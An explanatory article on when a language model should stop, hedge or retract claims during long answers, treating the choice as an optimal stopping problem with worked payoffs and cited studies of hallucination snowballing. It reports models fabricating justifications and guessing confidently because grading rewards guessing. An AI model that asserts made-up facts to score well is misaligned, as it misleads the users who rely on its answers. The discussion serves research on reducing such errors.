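# Deciding mid-generation when a language model should stop, hedge or retract a claim

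## Why long answers go wrong partway through

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and its answers read fluently whether or not they are true. Researchers call a fluent statement that is false, or that the available evidence does not support, a hallucination. A long answer, such as a biography or an account of a disease, makes dozens of statements, usually some true and some false, and the chance of a new error changes as the text grows. Before the answer ends, the model or a separate program that reads the text as it is generated (a monitor) can let the text continue, end it, hedge the next statement or retract an earlier one. How useful this is depends on where the errors come from and whether one error leads to another.

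### One token at a time

The unit of text that a model produces at each step is a token, a word or part of one. At each step the model takes in the question and the prefix, meaning everything it has written so far, and computes a number $f(s,y)$ for every token $y$ in its vocabulary, where $s$ stands for the question and prefix together. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, give the standard formula that turns these numbers into probabilities:

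$$\hat p(y \mid s) = \frac{\exp f(s,y)}{\sum_{y'} \exp f(s,y')}$$

The software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the prefix and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer $y_1, \dots, y_T$ to a question $x$ is therefore a product, with one factor per token:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

The probability of each token depends on all the tokens before it, and the sampling procedure never deletes a token it has drawn. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) treats this as the main structural weakness of autoregressive models, because an early error stays in place while the model generates the rest of the answer around it. The model can later write "that was wrong", but the wrong words remain in the prefix.

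Those words can affect what the model writes next even when they carry no relevant information. Sun and colleagues studied how Olmo-7B, a small open model, completes a passage about a successful singer born in New York. When they added the sentence "he never watched the Lion King", the model became more likely to name Elton John, who wrote songs for that film but was not born in New York. The added sentence gives no reason to think the singer worked on the film, but the association between the film and John was enough to make his name more likely.

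### Splitting an answer into claims

To say how wrong a long answer is, one first has to count its parts. Take this invented biography:

> Marta Lindqvist was a Swedish botanist, born in Uppsala in 1891. She studied alpine mosses and taught at Lund University. In 1934 she won the Norrland Medal.

The answer makes eight claims about the scientist that a reader could check separately: she was Swedish, she was a botanist, she was born in Uppsala, she was born in 1891, she studied alpine mosses, she taught at Lund, she won the medal, and she won it in 1934. Suppose a reference work gives her birth year as 1893 and shows that she never won the medal. Three claims are then false: her birth year, the medal, and the year she won it. The other five are correct, so the claim precision is 62.5%.

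Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, turned this count into what became a widely used measure. If $A_y$ is the list of claims in answer $y$ and $C$ is a chosen knowledge source, such as Wikipedia, then

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

and a model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it does not decline to answer. *OpenFActScore* (2025) describes the same calculation as two steps, extracting the claims and then validating them. The measure assumes that nobody can dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies meet these conditions tolerably well. Many other kinds of text do not.

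Precision also doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. If the Lindqvist biography ended after its second sentence, precision would rise to five out of six with no true claim lost. Ending it earlier, after the word "botanist", would make precision perfect but lose three true claims.

Min and colleagues (2023) had people check biographies of 183 individuals. InstructGPT averaged 26 claims per answer with 42.5% precision, ChatGPT averaged 35 with 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, averaged 41 with 71.5%. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% to 16% as its subjects became more obscure, and in all three systems claims near the end of an answer were less reliable than claims near the start. GPT-4o, a later and much better model, still had lower precision in longer answers. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked it for biographies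 of different lengths and measured a precision of about 94.5% at 100 words and 90.5% at around 500.

### The arithmetic of accumulation

High precision per claim does not make a long answer error-free. Let an answer contain 30 claims, each true with probability 0.97, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are true is

$$0.97^{30} \approx 0.40$$

so about 60% of such answers contain at least one false claim, although the average number of false claims is only 0.9. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the inverse calculation: with success probability $p$ per step, the chance of a flawless run falls to $s$ after about $\ln s / \ln p$ steps. At 0.97 per claim, a flawless answer becomes less likely than not at 23 claims. At 0.99 that point moves out to 69.

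A more pessimistic version of the argument applies the same power law to tokens. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces this version to Yann LeCun. If each token goes wrong with probability $e$, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, which falls quickly towards zero as the answer gets longer. Arbuzov and colleagues object that most tokens follow almost automatically from grammar and the text so far. They cite an estimate that only about 9% of tokens depend on distant context. They suggest that the number of these tokens grows more slowly than the text, in which case reliability would decline gently or even level off. The paper synthesises other people's results and reports no new experiment. Its reasoning fits an argument that keeps returning to a few premises better than a biography, where every sentence adds several new facts. The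 calculation above counts claims, so it already leaves out the automatic tokens.

Independence is the less plausible assumption, partly because claims in the same answer share a topic, and a model has learned more about some topics than others. Suppose that each claim is true with probability 0.995 on nine topics out of ten, and with probability 0.745 on the tenth. The average is still 0.97, but about 77% of 30-claim answers contain no errors, while answers on the tenth topic contain seven or eight on average. Errors cluster, so the first one a monitor finds strongly suggests that the answer is on the tenth topic.

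A second reason is that a false claim stays in the prefix and may make further false claims more likely, even on a topic the model could otherwise handle. Shared difficulty produces the same bunching of errors but calls for a different remedy. Repairing the first error protects the rest of the answer if that error causes the later ones, but if the model lacks the relevant knowledge, the repair fixes one claim and leaves the next as likely to be wrong as before.

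### Snowballing

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence that early errors can cause later ones. It tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes/no questions. In the first set, the models had to say whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, and the number always was. In the second, they had to say whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and none had. In the third, they were given a list of twelve flights among fourteen cities and had to say whether a traveller could get from one city to another, which was never possible.

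All three tasks need several steps of work, but the models usually answered before doing any. GPT-4's first token was "Yes" or "No" 95.67% of the time and ChatGPT's 98.40%. Average accuracy was only 16.6% for GPT-4 and 39.87% for ChatGPT, and a made-up justification followed every wrong answer. For instance, GPT-4 wrote that 9677 was not prime because it equals 13 × 745. Zhang and colleagues then gave each false claim to the same model in a new session, where ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. The models could identify most of these claims as false, but had generated them to fit an answer they had already given.

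One weakness of the experiment is that every claim in the second stage was false, so a model biased towards "no" would have scored well without recognising the errors. The design also forces the model to commit to an answer early, which an open-ended biography does not. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering removed most of the errors. The senator questions became trivial, and error rates fell to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. When GPT-4 still failed, snowballed claims appeared in about 95% of cases.

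### Larger models

Three years on, a study of Qwen3, a family of open models released in many sizes, asked whether scale makes the problem go away. In July 2026 Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, had the models write freely on 401 topics, and used a Claude model with web search to label each claim as supported or unsupported. Treating unsupported claims as false, the relative risk of a false claim after a false one is

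$$RR = \frac{P(\text{next claim false} \mid \text{this claim false})}{P(\text{next claim false} \mid \text{this claim true})}$$

A ratio of 1 would mean that knowing whether one claim is true does not help predict whether the next one is. Across all answers, the ratio rose from 1.28 in the smallest model tested for this to 2.85 in the largest. Topic difficulty could also explain the rise, since an answer on a topic too hard for the model will be a long run of false claims even if no claim influences its neighbours. Chakrabarti therefore repeated the calculation using only answers with at least one true and one false claim. The ratio still rose, but by less, from 1.08 to 1.71.

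| Model size (billions of parameters) | All answers: false after true | All answers: false after false | RR | Mixed answers: false after true | Mixed answers: false after false | RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 1.28 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.08 |
| 1.7 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 1.93 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 1.54 |
| 8 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 2.85 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 1.71 |

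The study's title overstates what this table shows. Larger models made fewer false claims in every column, including straight after a false one. From 1.7 billion parameters upwards, the difference between the two rates barely changes (0.40 to 0.42 in all answers, 0.20 to 0.21 in mixed ones), so the ratio rises because its denominator shrinks. A false claim is, however, a more useful warning in larger models. In the smallest model, nearly every claim is false, so one more error gives a monitor little information. In the 8-billion-parameter model, an error raises the chance that the next claim is false from 23% to 65%.

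Restricting the analysis to mixed answers doesn't rule out topic difficulty either. Suppose 20% of claims are false on easy topics and 80% on hard ones, with equally many of each, and claims within an answer don't influence one another. A false claim would then follow a false one 68% of the time and a true one 32% of the time, a relative risk of 2.1 without any snowballing. The restriction would keep most of these answers because they contain both kinds of claim. (It also errs a little in the other direction, because it excludes answers in which every claim is false.) Chakrabarti intervened more directly by running a larger model alongside the writing model and damping the writing model's choices where the two disagreed unusually. This cut later false claims by 35% to 74%, which shows that many later errors are avoidable. But the larger model was influencing the later tokens, so the result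 doesn't show how much harm the first false claim did.

### Changing the first error

Sinha and colleagues ran a cleaner test by editing the prefix and letting the model continue. Their task needs no outside knowledge. The prompt supplies a table of words and numbers, and at each turn the model adds one word's number to a running total. They planted wrong totals in the history and scored only whether the latest addition was right, so an old mistake did not count twice. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of planted errors rose, even in models with more than 200 billion parameters, but it held steady in Qwen3 models that reason at length before each reply. Chakrabarti ran the Qwen3 models with this reasoning turned off, so the results in the table above may not apply to models that use it.

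It is much harder to show that early errors cause later ones when a model is recalling facts than when it is doing arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues took GPT-4o's biographies, falsified the opening sentence (moving Harrison Ford's birth date by a year and a day, for example) and had the model continue. Precision in the remaining sentences was 91.2%, against 90.8% after the original opening. This is a weak test, since few later claims depend on a birth date, but they also found only a weak correlation, around 0.1, between errors in adjacent claims, and none between claims further apart. Similarly, *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, a 2025 benchmark that labels sentences as faithful or unfaithful, reports that an unfaithful sentence does not reliably predict whether the next one is unfaithful too. Zhao and colleagues' preferred explanation for why long answers go wrong is that the model runs out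 of facts it has learned well. When they asked for 400 words on a single part of a person's life, precision was two to three points lower than when the 400 words covered two parts.

Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, collected 111 answers in which a model had stated a wrong fact and then built on it. Replacing that fact with the correct one cut the share of answers with a later error from 92.5% to 48.1%. Replacing it with a different wrong fact worked just as well, so the drop is not clear evidence of snowballing. When asked the original question on its own, the models got it right in only 2 of the 111 cases, so the early error had rarely suppressed a correct answer. Selection probably accounts for part of the drop as well, because every answer was chosen for a first continuation that had gone badly, and almost any new continuation would look better.

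This evidence suggests that snowballing is real when later steps depend on an earlier one, as in a proof or a justification, but weak in a plain list of facts about a person. In such a list, a false claim is mostly a sign that the model has reached the limit of what it learned. A monitor can treat a false claim as a warning in both cases, but we shouldn't expect correcting one date in a list of facts to prevent errors in the next paragraph.

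### What can be done before the end

At any point in an answer there are four choices.

- **Continue:** the model writes the next token as usual, which is right whenever the text is still sound.
- **Stop:** the answer ends here, which suits the common pattern of true claims first and false ones later, known as semantic drift.
- **Hedge:** the model makes its next claim with expressed uncertainty, or in a less specific form.
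- **Retract:** the model says, later in the same answer, that an earlier claim was wrong, something models seldom do unprompted (none of the 111 original answers that Sadi and colleagues studied corrected itself).

The alternative is to check the answer after it is finished. By then the reader has usually seen it, since most chat products display text as the model writes it, and may have acted on it. Checking is also slow. Zhao and colleagues found that SAFE, which looks up every claim with Google Search, took almost 29 minutes and cost 49 US cents per answer. Their own method took about 7 minutes and cost 7 cents. The automated FActScore took 40 seconds but agreed with human checkers on only 70% of claims.

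Delay can also make errors harder to catch. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) followed false claims through a chain of models in which each reworked the previous one's text. By the last stage, a checkable statement had become part of a polished conclusion, and GPT-4o's detection rate had dropped by 21.1 percentage points. The share of false claims that survived was 42.2 points lower with checks at every handoff than with a single check at the end using the same tools. One model writing one answer does not rework its text in this way, so the gain there is probably smaller. Early checks can also do harm, since a monitor that interrupts a true answer removes claims the reader would have wanted, and it has to decide before the rest of the text is written.

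## The decision as an optimal stopping problem

Deciding whether to interrupt an answer partway through is an optimal stopping problem. Optimal stopping is the branch of probability theory that deals with when to act on information that arrives piece by piece. In a standard example, a person selling a house gets one offer a day and must accept or reject it without knowing what tomorrow's will be, while each day of waiting costs money. A model halfway through a biography is in much the same position, because it has already written some claims and can only forecast the rest.

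Optimal stopping theory began in statistics in the 1940s, when Abraham Wald worked out how to test a hypothesis by taking observations one at a time and stopping once they were decisive. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, extended this to any choice among several actions, where at each stage the decision-maker either commits to an action or accepts a penalty to take another observation. Snell (1952), in *Applications of martingale system theorems*, then treated the question of when to stop apart from its statistical setting.

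### States, actions and payoffs

In a long answer, a decision is possible at every token, but payoffs depend on claims, so the simplest version has one decision per claim. The decision-maker, which may be the model itself or a monitor, uses a state consisting of $s_n$, the question and the text generated through the first $n$ claims, and $b_n$, the probability that a particular claim is true given everything seen so far. That claim is usually the next one, but it can be an earlier one that later text may have made more or less plausible.

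The possible actions are to assert the next claim as it stands, hedge it, retract an earlier claim, or stop. A useful fifth action is to omit the next claim and go on to another. The payoff of each action depends on whether the claim is true, and $r(b_n, a)$ is the average payoff of action $a$ at belief $b_n$.

A stopping rule decides when to end the answer using only what is visible by then. "Stop just before the first false claim" is not a stopping rule, because nobody can apply it without knowing that the next claim will be false. In Thomas Ferguson's textbook *Optimal Stopping and Applications*, a stopping problem consists of a sequence of observations with a known joint distribution and a payoff for stopping at each point. Once a designer has specified both, the best policy follows from the Bellman equation:

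$$V_n(s_n,b_n)=\max\Big\{0,\ \max_{a}\Big[r(b_n,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[V_{n+1}(s_{n+1},b_{n+1})\mid s_n,b_n,a\big]\Big]\Big\}$$

Here $V_n$ is the largest total payoff the decision-maker can expect from this point on. Stopping adds nothing to the payoffs already received from earlier claims, so its value is 0. The value of any other action is its expected payoff plus the expected value of the state it leads to, assuming the best choices from then on. The answer has to end at the maximum length $N$, so $V_N = 0$, and the earlier values can be computed by working backwards from there. Chow and Robbins (1961), in *A Martingale System Theorem and Applications*, restate Snell's result in the same form, with costs in place of gains. The value at each stage is the smaller of the cost of stopping now and the expected cost of continuing, and the best rule is to stop the first time the cost of stopping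 is smaller.

Working backwards is infeasible for real text because, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{2500}$ possible answers of 500 tokens, and each is a separate state. In *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations*, Manzoor, Ascarza and Netzer (2025) faced this problem with telephone sales calls, where the state is the transcript so far and the actions are to wait or hang up. They worked out from recorded calls when it would have been best to quit, and trained a language model to imitate those decisions. On calls it had not seen, the model kept 130 of 132 sales while cutting total call time by 36%.

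Their method works because waiting does not change the conversation, so a recording shows what would have happened at every later point. Ending an answer early has the same property, because a finished answer contains all of its shorter versions. But hedging or retracting adds words to the prefix and changes what the model writes next, so a stored answer cannot show how the text would have continued afterward.

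### The threshold for a single claim

When only one claim remains, the future drops out of the equation and the problem becomes easy. Let a true claim earn 1, a false claim cost $c$, and silence earn 0. If the claim is true with probability $p$, asserting it earns on average

$$p - c(1-p) = (1+c)\,p - c$$

which is positive exactly when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a false claim does as much harm as a true one does good ($c = 1$), the threshold is 0.5. At $c = 4$ it is 0.8, and at $c = 9$ it is 0.9.

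Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, run the same calculation in the other direction. They start from the confidence $t$ that an examiner wants and derive the penalty $c = t/(1-t)$ that makes answering worthwhile only above it. They call $t$ an explicit confidence target, because the question itself would state both the target and the penalty. Targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The paper prints 2 for the middle one, but its own formula gives 3.)

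*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a version in which a correct answer earns $1-\tau$, a wrong one loses $\tau$ and an abstention earns 0, so the expected score for answering is $p - \tau$. Dividing all the payoffs by $1-\tau$ gives Kalai and colleagues' rule, which has the same threshold because multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change it. At $\tau = 0.85$, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a mistake loses 0.85, so one mistake cancels between five and six correct answers.

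### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". In the notation above, both $c$ and the threshold are 0. A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than an abstention.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with birthdays. They asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so under ordinary grading a guess scores 0.003 points on average, slightly more than abstaining. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, it loses 0.99 on average. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine grade answers as simply right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale,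 but its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. They conclude that tuning models to do well on such tests in effect tunes them to guess, and that adding a few hallucination tests won't outweigh this. They propose putting confidence targets into the tests that developers already care about. Some human exams have long done something similar, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT.

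A proof shows that guessing is optimal under this grading, and the survey shows that the grading is common. Neither the proof nor the survey measures how much of the guessing in deployed models comes from the tests. It could also come from how people rate answers during training, or from models that have no good estimate of $p$. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues have kept to their position and published the argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

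For long answers, a grader who counts true claims and ignores false ones has set $c = 0$, which rewards a model for padding its answer with guesses. A grader who measures only precision rewards a model for saying very little. Giving each true claim 1 point and each false one $-c$, with $c > 0$, avoids both problems.

The same formula can serve as a training reward. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) puts the target in the prompt and penalises errors by $t/(1-t)$, to train one model that follows whatever target the user sets. Earlier attempts failed. One group blamed the noise from training on targets across the whole range, and another argued that a single model lacks the capacity to suit every penalty at once. But Kalai and colleagues suggest that one model may be best at all targets if the prompt states them. In principle they are right, because the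 best policy compares the same $p$ with a different $t$ each time, but it is difficult to get a model to learn that comparison.

### Adding a hedge

A hedge is worth less than a plain assertion when the claim is true and does less harm when it is false. Take $c = 4$, and suppose that a hedged claim earns 0.6 if true and costs 1 if false. The average payoffs are then

$$\text{assert: } 5p - 4 \qquad \text{hedge: } 1.6p - 1 \qquad \text{omit: } 0$$

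Hedging beats omitting when $1.6p > 1$, or $p > 0.625$. Asserting beats hedging when $5p - 4 > 1.6p - 1$, or $p > 3/3.4 \approx 0.88$. The best policy is therefore to omit the claim when $p$ is below 0.625, hedge it when $p$ is between 0.625 and about 0.88, and assert it when $p$ is higher.

| Probability the claim is true | Assert | Hedge | Omit | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1.50 | −0.20 | 0 | Omit |
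| 0.70 | −0.50 | 0.12 | 0 | Hedge |
| 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0 | Hedge |
| 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0 | Hedge |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0 | Assert |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0 | Assert |

Without the option to hedge, the model would stay silent below 0.8 and assert the claim above it. With that option, it hedges between 0.625 and 0.88. Between 0.625 and 0.8, the hedge gives the reader information they would otherwise not get, and between 0.8 and 0.88, it softens claims the model would otherwise have stated flatly.

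A hedge isn't always worth having. If it earns $h$ when the claim is true and costs $d$ when it is false, there is a range in which hedging is best only if

$$h > \frac{d}{c}$$

In the example, $d/c$ is 0.25. A hedge so vague that a true claim is worth only 0.2 would never be the best choice, because plain assertion is better wherever the hedge beats silence. The payoffs also depend on readers, who will soon stop noticing "probably" if they see it in every sentence. A false hedged claim then does nearly as much harm as a false plain one. If $d$ rises from 1 to 3 while $h$ stays at 0.6, hedging is never best.

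Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that correct, incorrect and "I don't know" don't cover everything a model might say, and that stating exact probabilities can sound absurd (their example is claiming to be 1/365 certain of a birthday). They also mention leaving out details, as in "sometime in autumn" instead of an exact date. Unlike hedging, this raises $p$, because the vaguer claim is more likely to be true. Adding "probably" to "30 September" doesn't change how likely the date is to be right.

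### Looking one step ahead

Now suppose the answer has many claims, and a monitor can only let it run or cut it off. Let $m_n$ be the average payoff of the next claim, so that $m_n = (1+c)p - c$ with $p$ the chance that the next claim is true. A set of lecture notes titled *Optimal stopping* splits the benefit of continuing into a one-step part and a part that comes from later choices. For the answer this gives

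$$B_n = m_n + \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0, B_{n+1})\big]$$

and the best policy stops when $B_n$ is zero or less. The last term is hard to compute because it involves all the text not yet written. The one-step look-ahead rule ignores it and stops as soon as $m_n \le 0$, that is, as soon as the next claim has a negative expected value (or one of exactly zero).

Because the ignored term is never negative, this shortcut may stop too soon but never too late. It continues only when the next claim is worth making on its own, and continuing is then right because the monitor can stop immediately afterwards.

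Chow and Robbins identified a class of problems, called monotone, in which the look-ahead rule never stops too soon. In a monotone problem, once the rule stops, it would also stop at every later point, whatever happened in between. For example, suppose a biography moves from well-known facts to obscure ones, and its successive claims are true with probability 0.95, 0.90, 0.84, 0.78 and 0.70. At $c = 4$, the claims have expected values of 0.75, 0.50, 0.20, −0.10 and −0.50. The rule stops after three claims with an expected total of 1.45, the highest of any stopping point.

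*Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a later chapter of Ferguson's textbook, proves the general result by working backwards. Suppose the look-ahead rule stops at some claim in a monotone problem with a fixed maximum length. By the definition of monotone, it would also stop at every later claim. At the last decision only one claim remains, so looking one step ahead covers the whole future, and stopping is correct. At the decision before that, stopping is already known to be optimal after the next claim, so the only question is whether that claim is worth making, and under the look-ahead rule it is not. The same reasoning applies to each earlier decision, back to the claim where the rule first stopped.

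Several decisions about language models have this structure. A seller who can go back to earlier offers should stop once the best offer so far reaches the level $a$ at which the expected gain from the next offer $X$ equals the cost $k$ of waiting another day, $\mathbb{E}[\max(X - a, 0)] = k$. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) uses the same equation to decide how many complete answers a model should generate before picking the best one. Its method matched the quality of a fixed number of attempts with 15% to 35% fewer attempts.

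Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) study a model that repeatedly revises a piece of code in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*. Their system keeps the best version so far. Each revision tends to improve it by less than the one before, and most of the gain comes in the first three or four rounds. They prove that, under those conditions, the optimal rule is to stop once quality reaches a threshold that is the same in every round. With three commercial models, this rule balanced quality and cost better than any fixed number of rounds they tried.

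The total score of a long answer, by contrast, can fall, because a false claim takes away points that earlier claims earned. On average, biographies become less reliable towards the end, but a problem is monotone only if the condition holds in every possible answer.

### When a hard topic leads to an easy one

An answer that moves from an obscure topic to a well-known one violates the condition. For example, the biography of Marta Lindqvist, the invented botanist from earlier, might reach two claims about her schooling, each with a 0.7 chance of being true, followed by five claims about the history of Lund University, each with a 0.98 chance. At $c = 4$, each claim about her schooling is worth −0.5 and each claim about the university is worth 0.9.

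The one-step rule stops because the next claim is worth −0.5, so it earns nothing more. Continuing to the end would earn $-1 + 4.5 = 3.5$. Looking two claims ahead does not help, because both lose points. Looking three ahead does not help either, because the first university claim doesn't quite make up for the loss ($-1 + 0.9 = -0.1$). A rule continues only if it looks at least four claims ahead. Ferguson's chapter has a smaller example of the same problem, in which the rewards for stopping at successive points are 1, 0 and 2, and the one-step rule stops at the first.

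The chapter also describes an improvement that takes little extra computation. At each point, the monitor compares stopping now with stopping at each fixed later point, and continues if any later point has a higher expected payoff. In the Lindqvist biography it would continue, because stopping after all seven claims has a higher expected payoff than stopping at once. The rule requires a forecast of how reliable the model will be several claims from now. That forecast might come from the clear structure of a question or from an outline that the model wrote first.

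The model does even better if it can leave out Lindqvist's schooling and go straight to the university, which gets it the full 4.5. When leaving out a claim has no penalty, the model never has a reason to stop early, since it can do at least as well by skipping every doubtful claim until it runs out of things to say. Stopping becomes useful when the model can't reliably avoid the claims it is likely to get wrong, or when extra length itself burdens the reader.

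### Why an early retraction is worth more

So far we have assumed that each claim's probability of being true doesn't depend on earlier claims. If a false claim makes later ones more likely to be false, as in the snowballing experiments, then retracting it is worth more than the value of correcting that claim alone. We can calculate how much more with a two-state model.

Call the text sound if it contains no uncorrected false claim, and tainted if it does. Let the next claim be false 5% of the time in a sound text and 15% of the time in a tainted one. With $c = 4$, each new claim is worth 0.75 on average in a sound text and 0.25 in a tainted one. A false claim turns a sound text into a tainted one, and for now assume that nothing turns it back. If $S(n)$ and $T(n)$ are the expected future payoffs with $n$ claims left to write, then

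$$S(n) = 0.75 + 0.95\,S(n-1) + 0.05\,T(n-1), \qquad T(n) = 0.25 + T(n-1)$$

Subtracting one from the other gives the value of being in a sound text instead of a tainted one, $D(n) = S(n) - T(n)$:

$$D(n) = 0.5 + 0.95\,D(n-1) = 10\,(1 - 0.95^n)$$

With ten claims remaining, $D$ is about 4.0, equal to the loss from the false claim itself. It grows more slowly than the number of remaining claims because a new error may still appear in a sound text.

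Next, allow one retraction. The reader has already seen the false claim, so suppose that retracting it recovers 3 of the 4 points it cost. Retracting a true claim by mistake loses 2, one for the claim and one for the confusion. If the claim is false with probability $q$, and retracting it makes the text sound again, the retraction is worthwhile when

$$q\,\big(3 + D(n)\big) > 2\,(1-q)$$

| Claims still to write | Extra value of a sound text | Value of retracting a false claim | Retract if the chance it is false exceeds |
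|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 40% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 5.3 | 28% |
| 10 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 22% |
| 20 | 6.4 | 9.4 | 18% |

Retracting a false claim is more than three times as valuable with twenty claims to go as it is at the very end. The threshold for retracting also rises as the answer goes on. A one-in-four chance that a claim is false justifies a retraction early in the answer but not in the last sentence, so a monitor with one fixed threshold will retract too rarely at the start or too often at the end.

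These figures apply if the false claim causes the later false claims. If a hard topic causes them instead, as seems more common in biographies, a retraction leaves the error rate at 15% and is worth 3 points at any stage. A retraction may also fail to restore the lower error rate, because the wrong words are still in the prefix. If it restores the rate only half the time, the threshold with ten claims to go rises from 22% to 29%. Erasing the claim before the reader sees it avoids both problems but requires holding back the text.

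### What the formulation assumes

All these thresholds depend on knowing $p$. According to Kalai and colleagues, models that have only learned to predict text are often well calibrated, but further training for use as assistants can make their calibration worse. Asking a model how sure it is doesn't solve the problem. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found stated confidence poorly calibrated, and used 1,000 test questions to measure how often answers at each stated level were correct before converting the ratings into probabilities. Without such a correction, the rule can do worse than saying nothing. Suppose that claims stated with 0.9 confidence are true 75% of the time. The three-action policy above would assert them for an expected gain of 0.5 points each, but would actually lose 0.25 on average. Using the true probability, it would have hedged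 and gained 0.2 on average.

Kalayci and colleagues show that a system can sometimes estimate the probabilities it needs while it runs. Their system generates several complete answers to the same prompt, gets a score for each, and uses the scores to estimate how good the next answer is likely to be. A model writing a single biography gets no score after each claim, so it has to rely on probabilities estimated from other questions, which may not hold for the biography.

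The penalties for errors also need agreement. Getting a drug dose wrong by a factor of two may matter much more than getting a botanist's birth year wrong by two years. If the penalty $c$ is 4 for the birth year and 99 for the dose, the thresholds are 0.8 and 0.99, and one answer may contain both kinds of claim. Kalai and colleagues say that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but they consider this impractical because harm varies with the problem, the application and the user. They prefer to state a confidence target openly, even if it is arbitrary. This makes a test fair to the models being tested, but someone building a medical assistant still has to decide how heavily to penalize a wrong dose.

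Finally, adding up payoffs claim by claim assumes that a false claim doesn't change the value of the true claims around it. For some uses, a single error makes the whole answer worthless. Kalai and colleagues suggest that biographies could fit their framework if any answer with at least one falsehood counted as an error, though they add that degrees of error would be more natural.

Ferguson's chapter contains a problem with this payoff, about a burglar who keeps his takings until he is caught and then loses them all. If each job succeeds with probability $\beta$ and brings in 1 on average, he should retire once he has made $\beta/(1-\beta)$. If claims replace burglaries and $\beta = 0.97$, the answer should end after 33 claims, even though the next one is still 97% likely to be true. With separate payoffs and $c = 4$, that next claim would be worth 0.85 points, as would every later one. The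 burglar learns at once that he has been caught, while the model gets no immediate signal that a claim is false, but this doesn't change when to stop, because each chance of failure is independent of everything else.

Claims can also depend on each other directly. Saying that Lindqvist won the Norrland Medal in 1934 makes two claims, and if she never won it, both are false. Suppose there is a 0.85 chance that she won the medal and, if she did, a 0.9 chance that the year is right. The claim that she won passes the 0.8 threshold, but the claim that she won in 1934 is true with probability $0.85 \times 0.9 \approx 0.77$ and falls below it, so the model should mention the medal and leave out the year. A monitor that checked the year only on the assumption that she won would score it at 0.9 and pass both claims.

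## Signals that a claim is false, read while the text is being written

The rules in the previous section all use the probability that a claim is true. A system that acts mid-answer has to estimate this probability as the text appears, so it computes a score at each token that is meant to rise when the text is false. It can base the score on the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens, on what the model writes when it attempts the same passage several times, or on the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text.

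Researchers usually judge a score by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random false item above a random true one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a high AUC doesn't mean that 80% of the claims with a score of 0.8 are false. A designer has to check separately that scores match the actual rates of false claims before comparing them with a payoff threshold.

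### Token probability and entropy

The cheapest scores reuse numbers the model has already computed. One is the probability of the token that the software drew. Papers often give it as perplexity, which for a single token is one divided by that probability. Another is entropy, which measures how widely the model spread its probability over all the candidates $v$ in its vocabulary:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\,\log_2 p(v)$$

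Entropy is zero bits when one token has all the probability, and about 2.3 bits when five tokens share it equally. Suppose that a model writing the invented biography of Marta Lindqvist gives these probabilities at three points:

| Place in the text | Candidates for the next token | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| "a Swedish …" | botanist 0.97, chemist 0.01, painter 0.01, writer 0.01 | 0.24 |
| "born in Uppsala in 189…" | 1: 0.30, 3: 0.25, 2: 0.20, 4: 0.15, 5: 0.10 | 2.23 |
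| "She … alpine mosses" | studied 0.30, researched 0.25, investigated 0.20, examined 0.15, explored 0.10 | 2.23 |

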